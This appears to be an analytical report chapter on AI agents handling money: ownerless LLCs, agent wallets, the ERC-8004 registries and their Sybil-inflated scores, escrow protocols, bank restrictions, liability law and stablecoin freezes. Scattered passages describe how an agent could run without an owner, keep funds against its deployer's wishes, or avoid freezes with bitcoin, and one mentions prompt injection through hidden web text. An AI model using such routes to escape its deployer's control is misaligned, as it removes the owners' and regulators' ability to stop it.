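In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the lawyer Shawn Bayern proposes a way around the rule. He uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners, called members, are largely free to write its internal rules.

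1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money to the company.
4. She withdraws as a member.

The company now owns the money, and the program directs the company, which has no owner. The program acts through the company, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself.

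The last step is difficult because the model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, or that two such companies could each become the other's only member. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes, and a judge faced with a company that nobody owned might well look for a reason to side with Scherer. No court has yet ruled on the proposal.

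Wyoming's more modest law of 2021 lets a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes its decisions through blockchain programs, register as an LLC. As first passed, it allowed a DAO to declare itself "algorithmically managed" if its smart contracts could be updated. It also dissolved any DAO that took no action for a year. Such a company still has members, so software can run its daily business while people own it. An agent's deployer could do much the same with an ordinary company and a wallet.

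Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023 excluded artificial intelligence from legal personhood, along with animals, objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would state expressly that an AI system can't own property.

These laws mostly confirm what courts would have held anyway. They deny personhood to software but would not block Bayern's scheme, which relies on the company's personhood. A legislature could close this gap by requiring every company to have at least one human who ultimately owns or controls it.

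### Does an agent need a balance of its own?

Companies that want agents to pay for things disagree about whether the agents should hold any money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents should have permission to spend while the company keeps its cash in one place. On this view, the important part is the system that decides which agent may pay whom, how much and for what. The payment then goes through by virtual card, stablecoin or bank transfer.

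For a large buyer, it makes sense to give agents permission to spend from a central treasury instead of funding a wallet for each one. If a firm gives each of its 200 agents a wallet with $50, it has $10,000 spread across those wallets, and most of that may go unspent on any given day. With permissions, the money stays in the treasury until an agent buys something, and the firm can cancel an agent's authority without retrieving its leftover cash.

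Reppel and Nickerson, writing for Coinbase, take the opposite view. They say agents lack one fundamental ability, "to hold and manage money independently", and imagine agents that sell what they produce and pay for their own computing. A spending permission gives an agent nowhere to keep income, so it would not be enough for Agent B, which sells translations as well as buying glossary lookups.

But B doesn't strictly need a wallet for that. Its x402 price can list its owner's address as the payee, and the owner can give B permission to spend from the same address. The stronger reasons for a separate balance are practical. A payment channel requires a deposit before the first purchase. Two firms that share an agent may not want to give it access to either firm's treasury. A small balance is also a reliable spending limit, since the agent can't spend more than the balance. Coinbase compares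 its isolated portfolio to a gift card.

The two positions differ less in practice than in their slogans. AgentCore combines them: the user keeps a funded wallet, and the agent gets revocable permission to spend within a budget. Coinbase's wallet gives an agent a real balance, but the balance has caps and the agent can't access the keys. PYMNTS's approach suits an agent that buys from established suppliers for a company, while a separate balance suits one that trades small services with strangers all day, provided its owner can still withdraw the money. Only an agent meant to keep running without an owner would need a balance that no person could recover, and neither Coinbase nor PYMNTS argues for building such an agent.

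## Trusting an unknown agent

A wallet and a payment protocol let agent A pay agent B, but they don't ensure that B does the work. A settled stablecoin payment has no chargeback, so A has to judge before paying whether B will deliver.

Suppose A wants B to translate a contract. The translation is worth $60 to A and costs B $10 in computing, and they agree on a price of $40. If both are honest, A gains $20 and B gains $30.

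If A pays first, B can keep the $40 and do nothing, earning $10 more than if it did the work. If B delivers first, A can keep both the translation and the $40, and B loses $10. Two agents that deal only once and expect each other to cheat won't trade, so they miss a combined gain of $50. x402 usually settles payment before delivery, which puts the risk on A.

Repeat business can keep B honest. Suppose that after each honest sale there is a probability p that A comes back with another contract, and that A never returns after being cheated. By working honestly B can expect $30/(1 − p) in total, while cheating earns $40 once. Honesty pays better if

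30 / (1 − p) > 40, or p > 1/4.

This gives A no protection on a purchase it will make only once. It also fails if B can open a new address after each fraud and find customers who haven't heard of it. With a shared public record, B would risk losing other customers as well as A if it cheated.

### Three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes such a record for agents that have no existing reason to trust each other. It is still a draft, but its contracts have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and reached other blockchains within days. The standard has three parts.

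The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The file describes the agent and lists its services and where to reach them. The token's owner can also set the wallet that receives the agent's payments. Because the token is transferable and feedback is attached to the agent's number, someone who buys the token apparently also gets the agent's reputation.

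The Reputation Registry stores feedback on agents. Any address can post a score for an agent, with labels for what the score measures, unless the address belongs to the agent's owner or an authorised operator. Reviewers may attach proof of payment but don't have to. Whoever consults the registry chooses which reviewers to count, and the contract returns the average of those reviewers' scores, so there is no official rating.

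The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a mathematical proof or a hardware attestation. It is the part best suited to expensive jobs, but by mid-May 2026 it had no confirmed deployment on a main network, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

An agent's identity is also weak evidence of which model will do the work. In the Ethereum Magicians forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the agent's signature doesn't cover the language model behind it. B could collect good reviews with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. The survey *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, its authority over a wallet and its permitted tasks.

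### Who had registered by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that grew out of the crypto exchange Binance. Their data run to 13 May 2026 and contain 173,473 registrations. "Flagged" reviewers in the table are suspected Sybil identities, which are multiple identities that one party runs and presents as independent.

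| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

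The percentages in the second row come to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of all registrations. The paper's abstract describes their services as live, but an agent only needs a file that declares a service to be in this category, so fewer than that may answer a request.

About 53% of the agents on Ethereum and 37% on Base had no registration file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but few of the files listed a service. Bulk registration explains part of this. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, almost half the total. Some bulk registration is harmless. For example, a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But the agents seem to vary little, since just 50 descriptions covered 77% of the agents that had a usable one.

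### Why the scores are a poor guide

The scores don't share a scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, hundreds of entries in the score field are revenue figures, some in the thousands. The standard allows this so that developers can record whatever they like, but averaging these numbers gives a meaningless result.

One extreme score can also swamp all the others. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

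(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Capping scores at 100 prevents this but not slower manipulation. To raise an agent with four ratings from an average of 80 to 90, an attacker needs four ratings of 100, which cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one.

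Xiong and colleagues compare that cost with the x402 income of agents on Base. The median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of an attack. Faking a reputation was very cheap, but in most cases there was also little to steal.

At least 98.7% of the feedback on each network had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a USDC transfer of the type that x402 uses. The others may have paid another way or from another wallet, so this doesn't prove that their reviews are fake, but a buyer can't tell which ones are real.

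The Sybil figures need more caution. The researchers traced each reviewer's address to the account that first sent it money for network fees, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They excluded smart contracts as sources, but crypto exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so unrelated customers of one exchange could look like a single operator. A company that runs automated checks from many addresses would also get flagged, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

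Other evidence points to automation, at least in the largest groups, which moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so the 59.2% there is 45 addresses, and they wrote nearly all of the network's feedback. Where an agent also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The exact share of Sybil identities is uncertain, but these scores clearly don't reflect thousands of independent customers.

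De Rossi and his co-authors anticipated some of this. Their standard warns against averaging all reviewers and leaves other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Such services had barely emerged by May. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. Proof of payment alone would offer limited protection, because a seller can buy from itself and get the money back. If a marketplace charged a 1.5% fee, a fake $500 purchase would cost the seller $7.50, which is far more than a fraction of a cent but still cheap for a seller planning to steal $5,000.

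### A larger count in August

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Their total is more than twice the May figure, but growth can't explain all the differences between the two studies.

| Network | Identities, May | Identities, August | Feedback, May | Feedback, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 | 3,058 | 3,209 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 | 29,444 | 11,705 |
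| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 | 122,798 | 418,959 |

A count of registration events can't fall, because the blockchain keeps the old ones. Yet the August total is about 10% lower on Ethereum and 20% lower on Base. The feedback count on BNB Smart Chain fell by 60%, even though withdrawing a score doesn't delete it.

The totals probably differ because the May study counted events on the blockchains, while Jin and colleagues took each network's total from a public registry service. That service may have excluded or missed some records, but their paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, so the cause remains unknown. The May figures are better evidence for the three networks they cover. The August figures show that the registries have spread, but comparing the two totals would give a misleading growth rate.

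The August study also suggests that most identities are inactive or offer nothing. Only 20,922 (5.4%) listed a service that agents can call through MCP. Of 605 wallets linked to a sample of these, 74% had sent at least one transaction in 2026. An agent that lists a service is therefore much more likely to be real than a random entry in the registry, though a person could have sent those transactions.

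### Escrow

A can put the $40 in escrow, where neither agent can take it alone, instead of predicting whether B will deliver. The escrow pays B if someone confirms delivery and otherwise refunds A. Of the 669 feedback records on Base that came with an x402 payment proof, 668 pointed to the escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace system from the crypto project Virtuals that is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's similarly named protocol. In the Virtuals system, the buyer can appoint an evaluator to check the work before the escrow pays.

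Escrow removes the temptation to take the money without delivering, but the result then depends on whoever confirms delivery. The Agentic Settlement Protocol (ASP), a set of rules for refundable purchases that Mohammadkhani and colleagues published in August 2026, is unusually explicit about this dependence. It builds on an escrow contract that Coinbase and Shopify designed in 2025 and adds an operator that handles payments and connects the escrow to the seller's booking or order system.

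Take an agent that buys a plane ticket:

1. The airline reserves a seat until 3 p.m. The agent receives a signed offer with the price, the deadlines and the kind of evidence that will count as delivery.
2. The agent signs, and its money moves into escrow.
3. The airline issues the ticket, and the operator's software signs a receipt for it.
4. The operator presents the receipt, and the escrow pays the airline minus a fee.
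5. If the airline issues no ticket, the operator cancels the hold. If the operator does nothing, anyone can have the money returned to the buyer once the hold expires.

The deadlines have to prevent the agent from ending up with both the ticket and the money. Let t_issue be the last moment at which the airline may issue the ticket, t_h the moment at which the escrow hold expires and t_e the end of the airline's reservation. ASP requires

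t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ,

where δ allows for differences between clocks and M is the time the operator needs to complete the payment. With M at five minutes and δ at 30 seconds, the escrow hold must expire by 2:59:30 and the airline must issue the ticket before 2:54:30. If the operator still misses the deadline, the buyer can keep the ticket and reclaim the money, and the operator owes the airline the price.

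The evidence depends on what the agent is buying:

| Evidence | What releases the money | Time to challenge | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A result that the blockchain can check | None | Blockchain assets |
| Data commitment | A signed receipt that the buyer can compare with the seller's records | 24 hours, for example | Parcels, flights |
| Attested | The seller's own signed statement | 72 hours, for example | Repairs, custom orders |
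| Subjective | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

For the ticket, the receipt proves only that the operator's software reported a ticket with a certain number. ASP assumes that the airline's system is honest and that the operator doesn't invent evidence. A false receipt would leave a signed record that the buyer could use in a challenge, but the escrow would already have paid the airline. The refund would have to come from the airline's account or reserves and, if those were empty, from a pool that the operator funds from its fees. The operator would have to limit each seller's unsettled sales for this pool to cover the losses. The buyer would therefore be trusting a company that does much the same job as a card processor.

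The contract translation belongs in the bottom row. B gets paid when A accepts the work or an arbiter rules for B. But A can reclaim its money when the hold expires, so it seems that A could keep the translation, stay silent and take its money back if the arbiter hasn't ruled by then. To protect B, the hold would have to last longer than any dispute, which would tie up A's money for that long.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues give informal arguments that the design is safe but report no measurements. They plan to run thousands of purchases with deliberate faults, such as crashed operators and duplicate requests. Their first version will use only signed receipts for one seller, so it won't test how the system handles disputes over quality. The operator will also issue identities itself instead of using ERC-8004.

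### Payment tied to execution

ASP relies on someone to report what happened. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives that job to protected hardware for services that run as software. A payment channel alone doesn't solve the problem of who goes first, because it records only balances. *A402* adds the work to the channel, so that B can't collect its money without revealing the result.

B runs its translation program in hardware that even B can't tamper with, similar to the enclaves that guard wallet keys. A uses a vault, another protected program, to manage the channel.

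1. A deposits money in a channel. When A sends the contract, the vault sets aside $40 and forwards the text to B.
2. B's protected program translates it, picks a random secret t and encrypts the translation with it. It sends the vault the encrypted text and an unfinished signature that only t can complete.
3. The vault checks the unfinished signature and signs a payment that depends on t.
4. B reveals t to collect the money, and the vault uses t to decrypt the translation for A.

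If the vault stops responding, B can collect through the blockchain, but this also reveals the secret. In a simple version of the scheme, the finished signature s is the sum of the unfinished signature ŝ and the secret. Anyone who knows both signatures can work out

t = s − ŝ.

So B has to publish s to get paid, and publishing s gives the vault the key to the translation.

The guarantee depends on the hardware. Li and colleagues assume that its manufacturer is honest, that nobody has compromised the system that certifies it, and that the protected program can't be altered or read from outside. Their analysis excludes side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. The seller must also be able to run its service on such hardware. If B's program forwards the text to a model on another company's server, the hardware can verify the program but not the model.

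In their tests, a prototype running on a single server with 192 processor cores handled up to 2,875 requests per second and took about 0.35 seconds for each. A fixed delay of 0.2 seconds stood in for the translation service, and the network delays were artificial too. The results suggest that the added security steps are fast, but they don't show how a real service would perform.

On a test version of Ethereum, opening and closing a channel cost the equivalent of $3.35, against $95.02 for 100 separate x402 payments. The dollar amounts assume Ethereum's own fees, which are much higher than those on Base, where many x402 payments run. Most of the saving comes from using a channel at all, and x402 has since added channels. A402 differs from an ordinary channel by linking payment to result, and the paper relies on a security argument to support that link.

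### When quality is hard to judge

A402 can show that B ran the agreed program on A's contract, but not that the translation is right. If the program translates poorly, the hardware will still certify that it ran, and B will collect the full price. Requiring an agreed program partly answers the forum objection to ERC-8004, because B couldn't secretly swap in a cheaper model if the approved program included the model. But A would still need some reason to believe that this model was good enough for contracts.

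Some services avoid the problem because the buyer can test the result. If A orders code that must pass 50 tests, an escrow could pay B when the code passes, without an arbiter. Software can then replace a court on the narrow question of whether B has earned its fee, as long as the tests capture what A wants.

To judge a translation, somebody has to read both texts. A human expert might charge more than the $40 in dispute. Another AI agent could do it for a few cents, but A and B would both have to trust its judgement, and choosing an arbiter would be as difficult for them as choosing a translator was for A. Requiring the arbiter to put up money that it loses for bad rulings only helps if someone else can recognise a bad ruling. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore doesn't present blockchain records as a replacement for trust.

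Escrow also can't compensate for harm that exceeds the price. Suppose B's translation drops the word "not" from a clause and A's owner loses $20,000 as a result. The escrow can return $40 at most. A court could award more, depending on the contract, but only if there is someone to sue who can pay. An ERC-8004 identity provides a number and a wallet, neither of which necessarily leads to a company. Under ASP, the escrow also rejects refunds after a set period, so a seller who still owes one under consumer law has to pay it some other way.

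These systems therefore replace little of what contracts and courts do for expensive work of uncertain quality. They are more useful for small purchases, where nobody would have gone to court. An agent that spends five cents on a translation can test a seller on one paragraph, compare the result with another seller's, and keep its own record of who did well. Sybil reviewers can't alter that record. If B has no company behind it, a careful buyer will give it only work that is easy to check or so cheap that losing the payment wouldn't matter.

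## Who can refuse, freeze or reverse a payment

Suppose a person moves $100 from her bank to a crypto exchange, buys USDC and puts it in her agent's wallet. The agent pays a cent for a translation through x402. Later, the translator's owner sells the USDC for dollars and withdraws them to a bank. Each company can stop the money at its own step. If the agent had paid by card, the card's issuer and network could also have stopped the payment.

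| Party | What it can do | Basis | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Decline a transfer, block a login, close an account | Account agreement, money-laundering and sanctions law | JPMorgan Chase's limits on Zelle transfers, 2025 |
| Card issuer and network | Decline or reverse a charge, cancel a card or token | Cardholder agreement, network rules, consumer credit law | Visa and Mastercard stopped carrying donations to WikiLeaks, 2010 |
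| Wallet provider | Refuse to sign, lock the account | Terms of service, sanctions law | Coinbase blocked over 25,000 addresses it linked to illicit Russian activity, 2022 |
| Facilitator | Refuse to check or submit an x402 payment | Its own terms | A rate limit blocked every settlement in one of Ling and colleagues' tests |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze an address | Token contract, court orders, sanctions law | Circle froze addresses tied to the mixing service Tornado Cash, 2022 |
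| Blockchain operator | Leave out or delay a transaction | Control of the software, seldom any statute | Operators of the Sui blockchain froze about $160 million in stolen tokens, 2025 |
| Seller | Turn an agent away, cancel, refund | Its terms of sale | Amazon's ban on unauthorised agents |
| Off-ramp | Refuse a customer or a token, hold a withdrawal | Licence conditions, money-laundering law | Exchanges dropped Tether's USDT for EU customers, 2024–25 |

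Most of these parties can only refuse a payment. A refusal leaves the money with the payer, who can try to pay another way. A freeze is harsher because the holder still has the tokens but can't use them. A reversal takes money back from a seller who may already have delivered, and it is routine only for card payments.

Banks have broad powers over payments even without rules about AI. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase plans to restrict Zelle due to scam risks* describes terms that let the bank ask why a customer is sending money over Zelle, a US transfer service, and how she met the payee. If she doesn't answer truthfully, the bank can decline the payment. Regulators also act against sellers through the companies that process their payments. The Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that one processor agreed to pay $4.85 million and screen its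 merchants more closely, and another agreed to pay $12 million and accept limits on serving high-risk merchants.

### Banks shut out agents that log in

On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents operate customers' accounts. A spokeswoman said the bank does not permit third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in for them, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. An agent can still read balances through a connector such as Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, but it can't send money or pay a bill. The bank has given no date for allowing agents to do more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

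Reports give different dates for the change to Chase's contract. *Bankerna*, from the Swedish business outlet Realtid, dates the ban on third-party logins to 27 October. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for terms under which a customer who gives an agent account access authorises everything it does. The reports may describe different versions of the same agreement. The block itself was in place by 13 October.

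Wells Fargo chose to allow agents and assign the risk to customers. Its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and that it may block particular AI tools. According to Realtid, customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep proof to show the bank if asked, and they remain liable until they notify the bank. A spokesperson explained that customers can give and withdraw this permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it.

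That is a fair reason to require notice, but it doesn't settle what happens if the agent keeps going after the customer tells it to stop. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised this problem when the terms came out.

The rule extends one that Wells Fargo already applied to people. The bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since May, makes customers responsible for what their human delegates do, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". But delegates have their own usernames, and the bank can limit or remove their access, whereas an agent that uses the customer's password has no separate login or limits.

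Durva More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that Citi's new terms cover losses after an AI tool leaks a customer's login details, and that the bank says it need not investigate whether an agent acted against the customer's instructions. Citi's own agents are exempt. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that PNC's agreement, effective in December, bans transactions by outside agents unless the bank specifically permits them.

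There is little evidence so far that agents have caused large losses. Charles Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking attempts "in the tens and twenties" each week, a tiny number for a large broker. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that October's press reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, that agents could move savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves their money to earn more.

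The security argument still holds against a program that uses the customer's password. Such a program can do anything she can do online, and the bank keeps no separate record of its actions. The argument is weak against an agent with its own login, a spending limit and a list of permitted payees.

A pending federal rule could affect whether banks open such a channel. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an open-banking rule that required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties customers had authorised. A court blocked its enforcement. The CFPB is now reconsidering who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

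### Who pays when the agent errs

Regulation E is the central law for transfers from a US consumer's bank account, and it limits her loss from unauthorised transfers. Dayen's *The Smallest Regulations Can Make a Big Difference* gives the limit as $50 if she tells the bank within two business days, and says it can rise to $500 if she takes longer. She must report the transfer within 60 days to be sure of this protection. The bank can hold her liable for even these amounts only if it gave her certain disclosures beforehand, according to eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

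The outcome therefore depends on whether the transfer was "unauthorised". The eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings her no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her "access device" to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, so a password qualifies.

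Applied to agents, these words give clearer answers in some cases than in others:

| What happened | Probable result |
|---|---|
| She gives an agent her password, and it sends $2,000 instead of $200 | Authorised, so the loss is hers |
| She tells the bank to stop accepting the agent, and it pays again | Unauthorised, so the bank bears it |
| A thief steals her password from the agent's provider and logs in himself | Unauthorised, whatever Citi's terms say |
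| Hidden text on a website tricks the agent into paying a thief | Unclear |

The regulation refers to a "person", and an AI agent isn't one. A court could treat the agent as her tool, meaning she made the transfer herself, or it could treat the agent's provider as the person to whom she gave the password. Either way she would pay for the $2,000 mistake. The hidden-text case is harder because the thief caused the transfer but never had the password. CFPB guidance from 2021 protects consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sharing account information, but here the fraudster tricked the software.

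Realtid reports that no court or regulator has decided how the exclusion applies to AI agents, and *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that some lawyers expect litigation. The banks can't settle the question by contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, voids any term that waives a consumer's rights under the Act. Their new terms therefore matter most in unclear cases and for business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't cover.

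Credit cards offer a further remedy, the chargeback:

1. The cardholder disputes a charge with the bank that issued her card.
2. That bank usually credits her for the time being and reclaims the money from the seller's bank.
3. The seller's bank takes it from the seller, often with a fee.
4. The seller can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was valid.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

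This works well if an airline takes $385 and issues no ticket, but badly if the agent books the wrong city, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered. A signed AP2 mandate could even hurt the traveller. In Aviv and colleagues' camera attack, for example, the buyer had unknowingly approved an $80 limit, and the dishonest merchant could present her signature as proof.

Sellers have also begun to mention agents in their terms. Target now treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). The agent's provider could reasonably bear some of the loss, since it built the software that misread the instruction. Meta's assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, comes with cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and some other problems, Cybernews reports. That would pay for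 the wrong ticket if it covers Muse's own mistakes.

A buyer who paid in stablecoins without using escrow can only ask the seller for a refund or sue.

### Whose identity the bank has checked

When a customer opens an account, anti-money-laundering law requires the bank to establish who she is. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also asks who owns or controls it. After that, the bank uses passwords, devices and codes to check whether it is dealing with the same customer.

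An agent with a customer's password passes a bank's identity checks. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* cites an Axios report that banks struggle to tell agents from people and that some agents have telephoned a bank to get a task done. The bank still knows whose money it is, but it doesn't know which program is acting or what the customer allowed it to do.

The bank would be able to answer those questions if the agent had separate credentials. Agent card tokens already work this way, and Schwab plans connections that let agents read balances but not move money, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol that lets an agent announce it is acting for a customer. An announcement alone would help only with honest agents, so the bank would also need proof, such as a signature.

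Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account. That would catch many mistakes, but it would also stop agents from paying without a person's approval each time.

EU banks have less freedom to exclude third parties. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a licensed company can start payments from a customer's online account with her consent, and her bank can't refuse simply because a third party is involved. An agent's provider could apply for that licence. The customer would usually still have to approve each payment with two forms of proof of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint.

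If no company runs the agent's wallet, the only identity checks happen where money enters or leaves the blockchain. An exchange knows who bought $100 of USDC, but not which program later spent it. If an agent earns five cents from each of 50,000 strangers, the exchange that turns the $2,500 into dollars will ask the account holder, a person or company, where the money came from.

### How Circle and Tether freeze tokens

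Circle controls a list of blocked addresses in USDC's token contract. An address on the list cannot send or receive USDC. The contract checks the list for both ordinary transfers and the signed authorisations that x402 uses, so a payment from a blocked address fails at settlement even if the signature is valid. Circle can also pause the contract, which would stop every USDC transfer on that blockchain.

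Under Tether's contract for USDT on Ethereum, by contrast, a frozen address can still receive tokens but can't send them. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to someone else, such as the victim of a theft. This is the nearest thing stablecoins have to a chargeback, but the issuer decides whether to do it, and the process suits large thefts rather than small disputes, such as one over a bad translation.

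Tether froze about $3.3 billion in USDT at some 7,300 addresses from 2023 to 2025, and Circle froze about $109 million at 372 addresses, according to the compliance firm AMLBot. The averages are roughly $450,000 per address for Tether and $290,000 for Circle, far more than most agents hold. Tether froze more partly because more USDT is in circulation and partly because the company often acts when police ask, while Circle generally waits for a legal obligation such as a court order or sanctions.

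A freeze applies to an address rather than to the agent, which can keep paying from any other address it has. Freezing a contract that many people share can also affect users who have done nothing wrong. If Circle blocked the escrow behind a set of payment channels, for example, it would trap every buyer's deposit.

Still, Circle can freeze an agent's USDC with one transaction, even if the agent's key is sealed in protected hardware and nobody else can intervene. An agent that holds stablecoins can therefore keep a balance against its deployer's wishes (the fourth ability) only while the issuer permits it.

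### What the law requires of issuers and exchanges

The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, will require issuers to have the technical means to freeze, seize, destroy or block tokens when a lawful order requires it. Issuers will also need a licence and must back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Foreign issuers such as Tether must be able to obey the same kinds of orders if American exchanges are to offer their tokens. A rival therefore couldn't lawfully win customers in the US by selling a dollar token that nobody can freeze.

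The Act also treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law. Issuers must identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and comply with sanctions. The Act leaves much of the detail to rules from the Treasury and the bank regulators. An issuer's customers, in the usual sense, are those who buy tokens from it or redeem them, and agent B, which receives USDC from agent A, may never deal with Circle.

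In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) allows only banks and licensed e-money firms to issue a stablecoin tied to a single currency, and holders can redeem it at face value at any time. Circle obtained a licence in France in 2024. Tether did not seek one, so exchanges stopped offering its stablecoin, USDT, to their EU customers.

Money-laundering rules apply mainly to the companies between payer and payee. EU exchanges must send the names of the payer and payee with every crypto transfer, whatever its size. If a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and their own wallet, the exchange must verify that they control the wallet. The comparable American duty to pass on information starts at $3,000. A five-cent x402 payment between two wallets that no company runs falls outside these rules because neither side has an exchange to carry them out.

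A facilitator does stand between the two wallets, but its legal position is less clear. It never holds the money and can't redirect it, which is a good argument against treating it as a money transmitter. Regulators could still reject that argument if criminals came to rely on facilitators.

### Concentration in x402

x402 in principle lets sellers choose any facilitator, blockchain and token, but they have mostly made the same choices. In mid-May 2026, Ling and colleagues found that three facilitators handled 71% of transactions: Coinbase's with 32.7%, Dexter with 24.7% and PayAI with 13.5%. Base carried 54% of transactions, Solana 35% and Polygon 10%. On Ethereum-type blockchains, USDC made up 98.8% of the dollar value.

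Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares in percent, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The three facilitators alone come to

32.7² + 24.7² + 13.5² ≈ 1,862,

while USDC's share on Ethereum-type blockchains gives 98.8² ≈ 9,761. Both exceed the threshold, but they are very different problems for an agent that meets a refusal. A seller can switch facilitators by changing its settings, and then the same USDC arrives at the same address. If Circle freezes the buyer's address, switching facilitators does nothing.

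Coinbase runs both Base and the largest facilitator, and it sells wallets to agents. If the shares for blockchains and facilitators refer to the same transactions, Coinbase could have stopped between 54% and 86.7% (54 + 32.7) of x402 payments through Base or its facilitator, depending on how many of the facilitator's payments ran on Base. Ling and colleagues also point out that the networks x402 uses rely on centralised sequencers, the machines that put transactions in order. If Base's sequencer leaves out a user's transaction, the user can submit it through Ethereum instead, which takes longer and costs more.

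### Money that no issuer can freeze

Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company keeps a list of blocked addresses for it. Thousands of computers around the world maintain its ledger, and if some ignore a transaction, others will normally process it. The same is true of ether, Ethereum's own currency. WikiLeaks began taking donations in bitcoin after the card networks cut it off in 2010.

An agent could do the same, but it would find fewer places to spend the money. Nearly all x402 sellers on Ethereum-type networks want USDC. Sellers on the Lightning network accept bitcoin for small payments, but they are a separate and smaller market. An agent could exchange bitcoin for USDC whenever a seller wanted USDC, but the issuer would then have power over the tokens for as long as the agent held them.

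Bitcoin's changing price is a further problem for a program that pays its bills in dollars. Bitcoin reached about $126,000 in early October 2025 and fell to about $81,000 by late November. An agent that put $1,000 into bitcoin at the peak would have had around $640 seven weeks later. If its servers cost $100 a week, it would have needed $700 by then and would have run out of money, even before fees. It could hold a larger reserve to survive such falls, but then it would have to earn more before it could start operating.

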